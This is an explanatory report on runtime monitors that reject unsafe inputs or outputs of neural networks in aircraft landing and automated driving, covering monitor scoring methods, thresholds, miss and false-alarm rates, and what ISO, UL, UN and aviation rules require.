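# Runtime monitoring of neural networks for unanticipated hazards in safety-critical systems

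## Why neural networks are monitored in operation and how monitors decide

A runtime monitor checks a neural network during operation and rejects any input, set of internal values or output that it classifies as unsafe. Engineers build these monitors for cars, aircraft, drones and surgical robots. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than following a written design, and good test results are weak evidence of how it will handle kinds of input that the test set does not contain.

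In vision-based landing, for example, a camera photographs the runway during the approach, a network marks the runway's four corners in the image, and geometry turns the corners into a position for the aircraft. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) show an image on which their network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They present this as a common failure, not the result of an unusual image. The network also estimates its own error, and they warn of a worse failure on images unlike the training images, where that estimate can be small while the real error is severe.

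Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, deliberately made such images by taking crops from which all four runway corners were missing. They had trained a later network only on crops that contain a runway, and it has no output for "no runway". It divides the image into 256 patches, gives each patch a weight and returns the weighted average of the patch centres, which is always some point in the image. The downstream software would compute a position from that point as from any other, and on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels can put the position off by hundreds of metres.

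The 2025 system has a monitor against bad corners. It takes the computed aircraft position, projects the known runway corners back into the image and compares them with the corners from the network. If no possible position fits all four, the mismatch passes a limit and the monitor rejects the measurement. (If all the corners are wrong in the same way, they may still fit some position, and the monitor accepts them.)

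In safety engineering, a wrong position estimate is an error, while a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft descending towards the ground short of the runway. A threat is a kind of input that can make the network err, such as fog, a new type of object or a manipulated image. The size of an error does not reliably indicate how hazardous it is. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studies a network that estimates the position of a taxiing aircraft from camera images. On some images the network mistakes other runway markings for the centreline, an obvious failure, but on others its error is small and the system still fails.

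Engineers also define the conditions the system is designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). For a landing system, these might be clear daylight, a marked runway and a range of approach angles. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images, finds that published work on vision-based landing rarely describes its ODD in detail. The fallback is what the system does after an alarm, such as handing over to a pilot, braking or switching to a simpler controller. All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the guarantees in a safety case no longer hold once the system leaves its ODD, so something has to detect when it does.

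### Why no list of hazards is complete

The classical method is to list the hazards and derive from each a requirement that a simple device can check. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a mobile robot that must not hit people. A device can check this requirement without a neural network by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser.

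The same translation fails for a car's emergency brake. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stops for every object is of little use. A camera image contains the difference, but then somebody has to define "pedestrian". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary's "a person going on foot" and finds that the specification needs rewriting to reflect what its writers meant. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that no complete definition exists, because a formal rule for "pedestrian" has to use other concepts, which have no definition in terms of pixels either.

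The training data serves as the neural network's specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it an implicit and imprecise one. A situation missing from the data is then a gap in the specification, but nobody can find it by reading, as they could in a written document.

Ferreira and colleagues accept that standard hazard analysis tools can find top-level hazards such as "the car hits a pedestrian". The analysis can miss more specific ones. A car that brakes hard on an empty motorway because it mistakes a figure on a poster for a person is in a hazardous state, but analysts will list that state only if someone has imagined the error behind it. Conditions also change after the analysis is finished, as sensors age and people find new uses for the system. The road standard ISO 21448 allows for this by sorting scenarios into known and unknown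 ones.

Researchers usually sort the threats into three families. The first is new classes, often called "novelty". Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained to label street scenes that is shown a dog crossing the road but has no label for dogs. It cannot label the dog correctly because a classifier must by definition output one of the classes it learned (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*).

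When an input's appearance changes, the right answer is still among the network's possible outputs, but the network may not produce it. Such changes include fog, snow, night and faulty camera pixels, as well as shifts in content, such as people in winter clothes when the training pictures were taken in summer, or a truck lying on its side. The type of change affects which fallback is useful, since a backup sensor can help with a broken camera but not with an overturned truck.

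In adversarial manipulation, someone deliberately alters an input so that the network errs with high confidence, for example by painting black lines on a road so that a car mistakes them for a lane. Ferreira and colleagues expect such inputs to fool general-purpose monitors too, and they recommend specific defences.

### From a score to an alarm

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that most monitors follow. The designers choose a function that scores each input and fit it, usually on the network's training data. They then score a second set of labelled images and record whether the network was right about each one. They sort the scores, try a cut at every position, and set the threshold $\tau$ at the cut that best balances caught errors against needless rejections. In operation, the monitor computes a score $s(x)$ for each new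 image $x$. When higher scores indicate more familiar-looking inputs, the monitor accepts the image if $s(x) > \tau$ and otherwise raises an alarm, and the fallback takes over.

Many papers don't search for a threshold and instead set it so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. This is harmless for comparing methods, but the choice matters a good deal when the monitor runs on a vehicle.

Monitors differ mainly in where the score comes from. The simplest kind has no learned score and checks rules taken from the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for a runway detector. It reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image unless, among other limits, the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with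 no more than 10 degrees of roll. An engineer can verify such a monitor line by line, but it covers only what other sensors measure. The detector's ODD also requires clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset records no weather, so the monitor checks only position and attitude.

The next kind of monitor checks the image before the network processes it. Dario and colleagues compute four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a distribution to each number over the training images and reject any image with at least one number in an extreme tail, say the outermost 1%. With four such limits, the monitor would reject between 1% and 4% of the training images themselves. It will probably accept an image of a dog on the road, since the dog barely changes the brightness of the scene.

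Feature-based monitors read the network's internal values. Let $h(x)$ be the list of values in the last layer before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute from the training images the mean $\mu_c$ of these values for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how far the values normally spread in each direction. The score is

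$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to the spread of the training values in each direction. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4.

Henzinger and colleagues use boxes instead of a distance. For each class, they collect the internal values of the training images that the network classified correctly, group them into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster by storing the lowest and highest value of every neuron. At runtime the network predicts a class, and the monitor accepts the prediction if the new image's values lie inside one of the boxes for that class. In their small example with two neurons, one class has the box $[0,\,0.04]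 \times [0.27,\,0.39]$. When the network predicts this class, the monitor accepts an image with the values (0.03, 0.35) and rejects one with (0.03, 0.45). It also rejects an image whose values lie in the other class's box. It accepts an image at (0.04, 0.39), although no training image came near that corner, because the box includes every combination of values within its ranges. The method has no explicit threshold, but the designer can enlarge the boxes, which has the same effect as moving one.

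The last kind uses only the network's output. Before it names a class, a classifier produces one number $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into values that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the largest of these as the score, the maximum softmax probability:

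$$s(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

They warn that it misleads as a measure of confidence when viewed in isolation, since wrong answers can also get high values. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, trace part of the problem to the formula. Softmax depends only on differences between logits. A two-class network with logits 10 and 5 and one with logits 3 and −2 both give 0.993, though the first responded far more strongly. Their energy score keeps the overall level:

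$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant, often 1, and the monitor rejects if $-E(x) \le \tau$. In the two-class illustration $-E$ is about 10 in one case and 3 in the other. In a real pair of images from their tests, one from the training classes and one a photograph of a house number, the softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, while the values of $-E$ were 11.19 and 7.11.

### Outside the domain, outside the data, outside the model's competence

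These methods rest on three different ideas of what makes an input unsafe. Hodge and colleagues illustrate them with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training set held only a few pictures of it, so it is out-of-distribution (OOD) or nearly so, meaning that it differs from the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered, because of how its developers set up the training, and its output is then wrong even though images of that sign resemble the training data.

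Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) if this particular network gets it wrong. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one, the model's scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and everything else is OMS. Another network for the same task has another scope. Whether an input is OOD, by contrast, depends on the data alone.

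Researchers have argued convincingly that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only a proxy for detecting errors. One problem is that nobody can say where the distribution ends. When they brightened test images step by step, a network's accuracy fall from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If the images at 80.4% accuracy already count as OOD, a perfect OOD monitor rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one. The other problem, which affects safety, is that even a perfect OOD monitor misses errors. The researchers simulated one by giving it the true OOD labels. In at least half of the 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on images that looked like the training data. It did worse in tests with changed appearance and adversarial images.

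Researchers define these terms differently. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by where they take their data, and count every monitor that reads features or outputs as an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor. This includes the Mahalanobis, box, softmax and energy scores, which their inventors mostly presented as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. They group them this way because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from an error in processing an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. In their 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" in a third sense, for an image in which the network finds too few of the runway features it normally relies on. The network could still answer correctly by luck on such an image. For safety, the definition by Guérin and colleagues, which depends on whether the output is correct, is the useful one,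 because the brakes or flight controls receive the output whether it is right or wrong.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how a monitor with a fixed threshold performs on a given set of images. The miss rate is the share of the network's wrong outputs that the monitor accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the monitor rejects. Papers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Suppose a network gives 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the monitor rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The miss rate is 20% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Of the 135 alarms, 95 are false because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones.

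Even a low false alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms on a moving vehicle, because the monitor checks many images a second. The usual 95% setting gives a false alarm rate of 5%. At 10 images a second, that means an average of one false alarm every two seconds, or about 1,800 an hour, if nearly all the network's outputs are correct. The 2025 landing network ran at 30 to 60 images a second, where the same rate would give 1.5 to 3 false alarms every second. Getting down to one an hour at 10 images a second would require a rate of about 0.003%. A system can filter out isolated alarms by waiting for several in a row before it acts, but this does little when a whole stretch of road triggers the monitor, and waiting leaves the vehicle less time to react.

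Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms and raises misses. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen wrong output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5, and scores that rank every wrong output as more suspicious than every correct one give 1. In OOD tests, the AUROC compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones.

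The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot be used to set the threshold. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the right threshold ten times larger. A high AUROC also does not guarantee that a monitor will perform well at the chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on everyday objects with photographs of house numbers. The softmax score had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score (91.9% against 91.0%), but at the usual 95% threshold setting it wrongly accepted more of the house numbers (48% against 36%). Valentin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for distinguishing image crops with a runway from those without one, but the miss rate cannot be derived from that figure.

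When a threat is unforeseen, a monitor can have a perfect AUROC and still miss every error. For example, a monitor might give scores of 8 to 12 to correct outputs and 2 to 5 to errors in fog, with the threshold set at 6. Suppose the network is always wrong under a new threat, and these errors score from 6.5 to 7.5. The AUROC for the new threat is 1 because every error scores below every correct output, but the monitor accepts all the errors because their scores are above the threshold.

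### The threats nobody sampled

The designers could have avoided this by moving the threshold to 7.8, but only if they had examples of the new threat. Dang and colleagues point out that engineers who have such examples will typically add them to the training data, which gives the network a chance to learn the right answer. A monitor therefore usually matters less for threats that engineers know well enough to tune it for. Lee and colleagues had already objected to an earlier method because choosing its settings required samples of OOD images, which designers often cannot get in advance.

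The argument has exceptions. More training does not help when the camera has gone dark or fog hides the runway completely, so a monitor tuned on known examples is useful there. Adversarial images may also remain a danger after the network has trained on some of them. But a safety analysis can identify these threats, and a simple sensor check would be enough for several of them. That leaves the monitor to handle the threats that no one sampled. Designers can measure its false alarm rate in advance, at least for conditions like those in their data, but they cannot directly measure its miss rate on unsampled threats. The nearest substitute is to leave a known threat out of the tuning and then test the monitor on it, as Dang and colleagues did.

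## What road vehicle standards require

Car makers design automated driving functions to a handful of voluntary standards. A UN regulation will also take effect in January 2027 and will be legally binding in the countries that apply it. None of these documents requires a runtime monitor for a neural network or sets a miss rate for one. They differ in the evidence a manufacturer must produce about hazards it has not identified.

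### ISO 26262 and parts that break

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. The standard covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause, then rate each hazard in each driving situation for how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often cars are in that situation (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three ratings produces the same result. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

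Suppose the steering locks at motorway speed. People may die (3), cars are often on motorways (4) and hardly any driver could keep control (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. A failure that is equally severe and hard to control, but is dangerous only in a situation that most drivers meet a few times a year (2), totals 8, which is level B.

A higher level means stricter development and testing. It also means that safety mechanisms must catch a larger share of hardware failures. A safety mechanism detects a fault and keeps it from causing harm. Extra check bits can reveal a corrupted memory cell, for example, and a second processor can repeat a calculation and compare the results. Engineers measure such a mechanism by its diagnostic coverage,

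$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a rate of failures per hour. If a memory chip fails 100 times in a billion hours and the check bits catch 99 of those failures, the coverage is 99%, and one uncaught failure per billion hours remains. At level D the standard's targets are roughly 99% coverage of faults that could cause a hazard on their own, and fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours.

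Software does not wear out, so it has no such failure rate. ISO 26262 treats software faults as systematic, and developers must prevent or find them through reviews and tests, and by tracing every requirement into the code. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the standard as covering both systematic faults and random hardware faults.

Both categories apply to the computer that runs a neural network. If a chip flips a bit in the network's stored weights, ISO 26262 applies as usual. But the network can mistake an overturned truck for open road even when no part has failed and the code computes exactly the function that training produced. To call this error a systematic fault, engineers would need a specification to compare the network with, and the specification is the training data. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*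 (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) traces this gap to the standard's origins in deterministic software, whose limits engineers could write down beforehand.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) nevertheless offers a runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor, called FAME, checks the behaviour of a learned component against formal specifications while it runs. To qualify as a safety mechanism, it needs sufficient diagnostic coverage, but this can't be established in the same way as for a memory chip, where engineers know the ways the chip fails and have measured how often each occurs. For a monitor, the counterpart of diagnostic coverage is recall, the share of wrong outputs it catches. That share is taken over every wrong output the network will produce on the road, including those caused by threats that nobody sampled. Recall measured on a test set holds only for the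 mix of threats in that set.

ISO 26262 requires safety mechanisms and sets figures for them, but those figures apply only to hardware. Its hazard analysis works from a list, and the standard requires no separate evidence about what the list leaves out.

### ISO 21448 and the four areas

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that work as designed when the design is not good enough for the situation. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", and engineers usually call the standard SOTIF. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

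| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

For example, a flatbed truck is carrying stop signs along a motorway to some roadworks. The neural network in the car behind it correctly recognises a stop sign, and the car brakes hard in fast traffic. As long as nobody at the manufacturer has thought of this scenario, it is unknown and hazardous (area 3). Once a test driver reports it, it becomes known and hazardous (area 2), although the danger on the road is the same.

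The engineers change the software to ignore signs that move relative to the road. They test the change behind trucks at various distances, and when the tests pass, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous (area 1). If the car had used a map from the start to ignore stop signs on motorways, the truck would have been harmless even though no one had considered it (area 4).

Later the truck parks on an ordinary street. Its signs no longer move and the map allows stop signs there, so the car stops in the middle of the road. This variant is unknown and hazardous, even though the engineers have recorded stop signs on trucks as a solved problem. Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how much detail someone has used to describe it, and the standard cannot set that level of detail in advance.

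Hodge and colleagues (2026) describe the clauses that apply. Clause 7 requires manufacturers to identify triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to hazardous behaviour. Clause 9 requires a strategy for verification and validation. Clause 10 covers testing known scenarios, and clause 11 requires manufacturers to evaluate unknown ones, with methods such as simulation and randomised scenarios. Long drives on public roads are also used to evaluate unknown scenarios. All these methods rely on chance to produce a situation that no engineer would have written down. A simulator can combine only the objects and weather that its makers built into it.

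The standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer. Before testing, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, for instance that the function must cause no more rear-end collisions per hour than human drivers do. The manufacturer then uses this criterion to derive a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without such a collision. Hodge and colleagues also mention the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that a manufacturer keeps reducing risk until the cost of a further reduction would far exceed its benefit.

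Road driving toward a validation target provides evidence about threats that nobody listed. A long drive without incident puts an upper limit on how often unknown hazardous scenarios, taken together, are likely to occur on those roads, though it identifies none of them. The distances can be very long, and the result applies to the whole car, not to the monitor alone. When nothing happens, the network may have been right, the monitor may have rejected a wrong output, or the monitor may have accepted one that did no harm. To learn the monitor's miss rate from the same drive, engineers would have to record the images and find the network's errors afterwards.

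Clause 13 also requires the manufacturer to have a process for collecting, assessing and acting on reports from cars in use. Documents on road vehicles often call this monitoring too, so it can be confused with runtime monitoring. Field monitoring informs the manufacturer after a car has met a new threat, whereas a runtime monitor has to detect the threat within a fraction of a second, while the car can still respond.

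ISO 21448 does not require a runtime monitor. A manufacturer that finds a weakness during the analysis may add a monitor, fit a better sensor, restrict the ODD or have the system hand control back to the driver.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and its lifecycle

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), the first specification for AI in road vehicles. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it has less standing than a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI components that malfunction and ISO 21448 to AI components that work but are not good enough. Its scope includes AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a monitor that is itself a learned model.

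Hazard analysis lies outside the scope of PAS 8800. A vehicle-level team carries it out under the older standards and passes the resulting safety requirements to the AI developers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done the hardest step, turning the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper finds that the older standards do not provide this breakdown for level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and otherwise hand over to a human.

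The developers start the AI safety lifecycle with these requirements. They describe the inputs that the AI component will receive, refine the requirements to suit the component, choose a design, assemble the data, train the model and test it, first alone and then in the vehicle. As they work, they build an assurance argument, the part of the safety case about the AI component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that weaknesses found in operation are one recommended source of new requirements, which makes the lifecycle a loop. As an example, the paper derives requirements for a module that detects whether a car is inside its geofence, the geographical part of its ODD.

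Three parts of PAS 8800 apply directly to runtime monitors. Clause 9.5.5, on "metrics, measurements and threshold design", is about one page long in a document of more than 160 pages. It is in the chapter on deriving requirements, so developers consider the threshold before they choose the design. The specification sets no general limit on misses or false alarms. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on products or processes. Developers therefore have to justify their own metric and threshold in the assurance argument. A threshold tuned only on known threats can meet this requirement if the assessor accepts the justification.

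Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers architectural and development measures. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, manufacturers must define enough measures of either or both types to reduce the risk from AI errors, and argue that the combination is effective. A monitor is an architectural measure and additional training data is a development measure, so a manufacturer can comply without a monitor if it can argue that training was enough. The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* has an annex of possible measures, with entries on redundancy, OOD data and "dynamic environment monitoring". The annex is informative, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

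Clause 14, on operation, covers technical safety measures in the car, guidance for users, the collection of field data, regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining with renewed approval. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring of AI behaviour and performance as part of the lifecycle. The specification thus includes monitoring in the process but leaves the manufacturer to decide what the monitor reads, when it raises an alarm and how well it must perform.

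### A stop-sign detector, worked through

Hawkins applies PAS 8800 to a single component, a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. An analysis in line with ISO 26262 first determines how many stop signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles. Engineers then use an estimate of the number of stop signs along those miles to convert this limit into a permissible probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so they also consider how many detections the car needs and its stopping distance.

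The result is three safety requirements. When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95% of frames. When there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames (the original wording is ambiguous, but this is the likely meaning). It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The wording of the 95% requirement allows two patterns of failure. In the first, the network misses a sign in a few scattered frames. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera taking 10 images a second records about 58 frames, and the car still stops if the network misses three of them. In the second, the network finds 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never finds the other five. An unfamiliar hazard is likely to produce the second pattern, because something like snow frozen onto a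 sign is there in every frame.

Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a measure that developers can use in training, mean average precision. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes that the network draws around signs. The network must reach at least 0.90, and it must do so across a list of conditions:

- rain and fog, each at four levels from none to high
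- four settings for glare
- three levels of ambient light
- three degrees to which something hides the sign
- three degrees of damage to the sign

The data must include every viable combination. If all are viable, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, an average of about 30 images per combination across all classes. Covering every class in every combination would require at least 74,304 images, more than the dataset contains. The data has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

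For verification, people who did not help develop the network assemble a separate set of images. The set includes extreme values from the list and, on experts' advice, combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In the fog test, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the vehicle team, which can then protect the car against them.

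All of this work concerns conditions that somebody wrote down. PAS 8800 does allow for some imagination in testing. One method it takes from ISO 26262 is "error guessing", in which engineers use their experience to guess where a component might fail. Hodge and colleagues read the specification as also requiring synthetic edge cases, to expose gaps in the data and in the model. An edge case in their sense lies at the boundary of the ODD, so engineers generate it by pushing known parameters to unusual values. Neither method reliably finds threats that the list doesn't already cover.

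The example contains a runtime monitor, though Hawkins does not call it one. The pre-processing step may reject an image before it reaches the network if the image is too dark or too noisy, or if the camera has dead pixels or other damage. A rejection could trigger a fallback in the wider system. This step resembles the checks on brightness and image edges that Dario and colleagues built for their runway detector. It could also use the fog result by rejecting any image hazier than 0.5. But the step is optional, and no requirement in the example sets a miss rate or a false alarm rate for it. It also guards only against named threats, so it would let through the stop sign on the back of a truck, which is sharp and well lit.

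### Goals without methods

Hodge and colleagues (2026) criticize PAS 8800 for specifying what manufacturers must achieve but not how they can verify it, measure it or trace it to evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which covers language models in cars, sketches a safety argument about a hazardous delay in steering and similarly finds the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for that purpose.

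ISO answers in its introduction that nobody can write detailed requirements for so wide a range of uses while the technology changes so quickly. The history of monitoring methods supports this. If a standard in 2017 had prescribed the best-known score of the time, the maximum softmax probability, manufacturers might still have to use it, although researchers have since found scores that do better in many tests. The argument is weaker for evaluating monitors. A standard could require manufacturers to tune a monitor without some of the known threats, and then report its miss rate on those threats, without tying them to a particular method.

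ISO is working on successors to PAS 8800. On 3 March 2026, it received a proposal for a full international standard (ISO, 2026). It lists a proposal for a second part of PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), as abandoned on 16 March 2026.

ISO registered that standard as a project on 7 October, in two parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will refine those requirements for machine learning. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a technical report that ISO began on 2 June, may address the complaint about methods more directly, although technical reports only provide information and do not bind manufacturers.

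### UL 4600 and the counting of surprises

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It sets requirements for the safety case, which is the manufacturer's argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard contains long lists of hazards, design problems and common mistakes, and the manufacturer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor checks the safety case. UL 4600 prescribes no technology and no pass mark for road performance, so a runtime monitor is again one option among several.

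It treats unknowns more explicitly than the ISO standards do. The manufacturer has to accept that its hazard list is incomplete, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking that argument once the vehicles are on the road. It does this checking with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, the safety case might claim that the car loses track of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet's records show three losses in 10,000, the claim is in doubt and the manufacturer has to act, even if nobody has been harmed.

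An indicator can also count surprises, meaning objects or situations that were not in the hazard list. If new ones keep turning up at a steady rate, the list is still far from complete. But the count includes only the surprises that somebody or something noticed. A manufacturer that counts its runtime monitor's alarms will record the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor rejected. It will not record the misses that matter most, which are the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepted without raising an alarm.

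### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the adoption date as 24 June and reports that the rules take effect in January 2027. The rules consist of two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and each country decides how much of it to adopt.

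The January draft of the UNECE's global regulation on automated driving systems requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley examined the same draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and found that it sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no technology. For example, the draft requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events but doesn't specify a detection rate. The manufacturer demonstrates safety through an audited safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on a track and on the road.

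Regulation No. 185 requires tests to cover the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The company sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The manufacturer must explain how it selects scenarios, including ones in which the system has to start a fallback, and must state the metrics and targets it uses to judge coverage. An assessor can accept the safety case only if the tests give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

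Tests beyond the boundary are useful for a runtime monitor because they show whether the system detects that it has left the conditions it was built for. But engineers still choose which boundary to cross. Coverage has the same limitation as the list of conditions in the stop-sign example. A manufacturer can test all 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage and report complete coverage without ever testing a sign on a truck.

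The word "foreseeable" lets assessors insist on tests for threats that the designers had no examples of but should have foreseen. Overturned trucks, for example, are rare in training data but clearly foreseeable. For threats that neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thought of, the rules rely on measures taken after release. Manufacturers must record data from the driving system, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use them to update their list of hazards.

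In October the European Commission proposed amendments to the rules that would require an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The site also lists a guidance document, dated 13 November, that explains what evidence authorities should expect, including for the safety case and for monitoring after release.

 

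Such a plan matters for neural networks because cars of the same model usually run the same network, so a threat that defeats the network and its monitor in one car can defeat them in the rest on the same day. The working group that will take up the next phase of the rules meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' copy of the agenda includes the safety case and in-service monitoring.

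## What aviation rules require

Aviation regulators set probability targets for hazards, while the road standards leave those targets to the manufacturer. The more harm a failure can do, the rarer it has to be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the targets for large aeroplanes in the guidance to its certification code, CS-25, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses nearly the same ones. Both regulators wrote these targets for equipment that breaks and software that people write. They are still working out what to require of a neural network and of the monitor that checks it.

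### One in a billion

For each aircraft function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or worked incorrectly. They call each such failure a failure condition and classify it by its effect. The class determines a probability target and a development assurance level, which sets how strictly engineers must develop the software and electronics involved.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
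|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, heavier workload, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No target | E |

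In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

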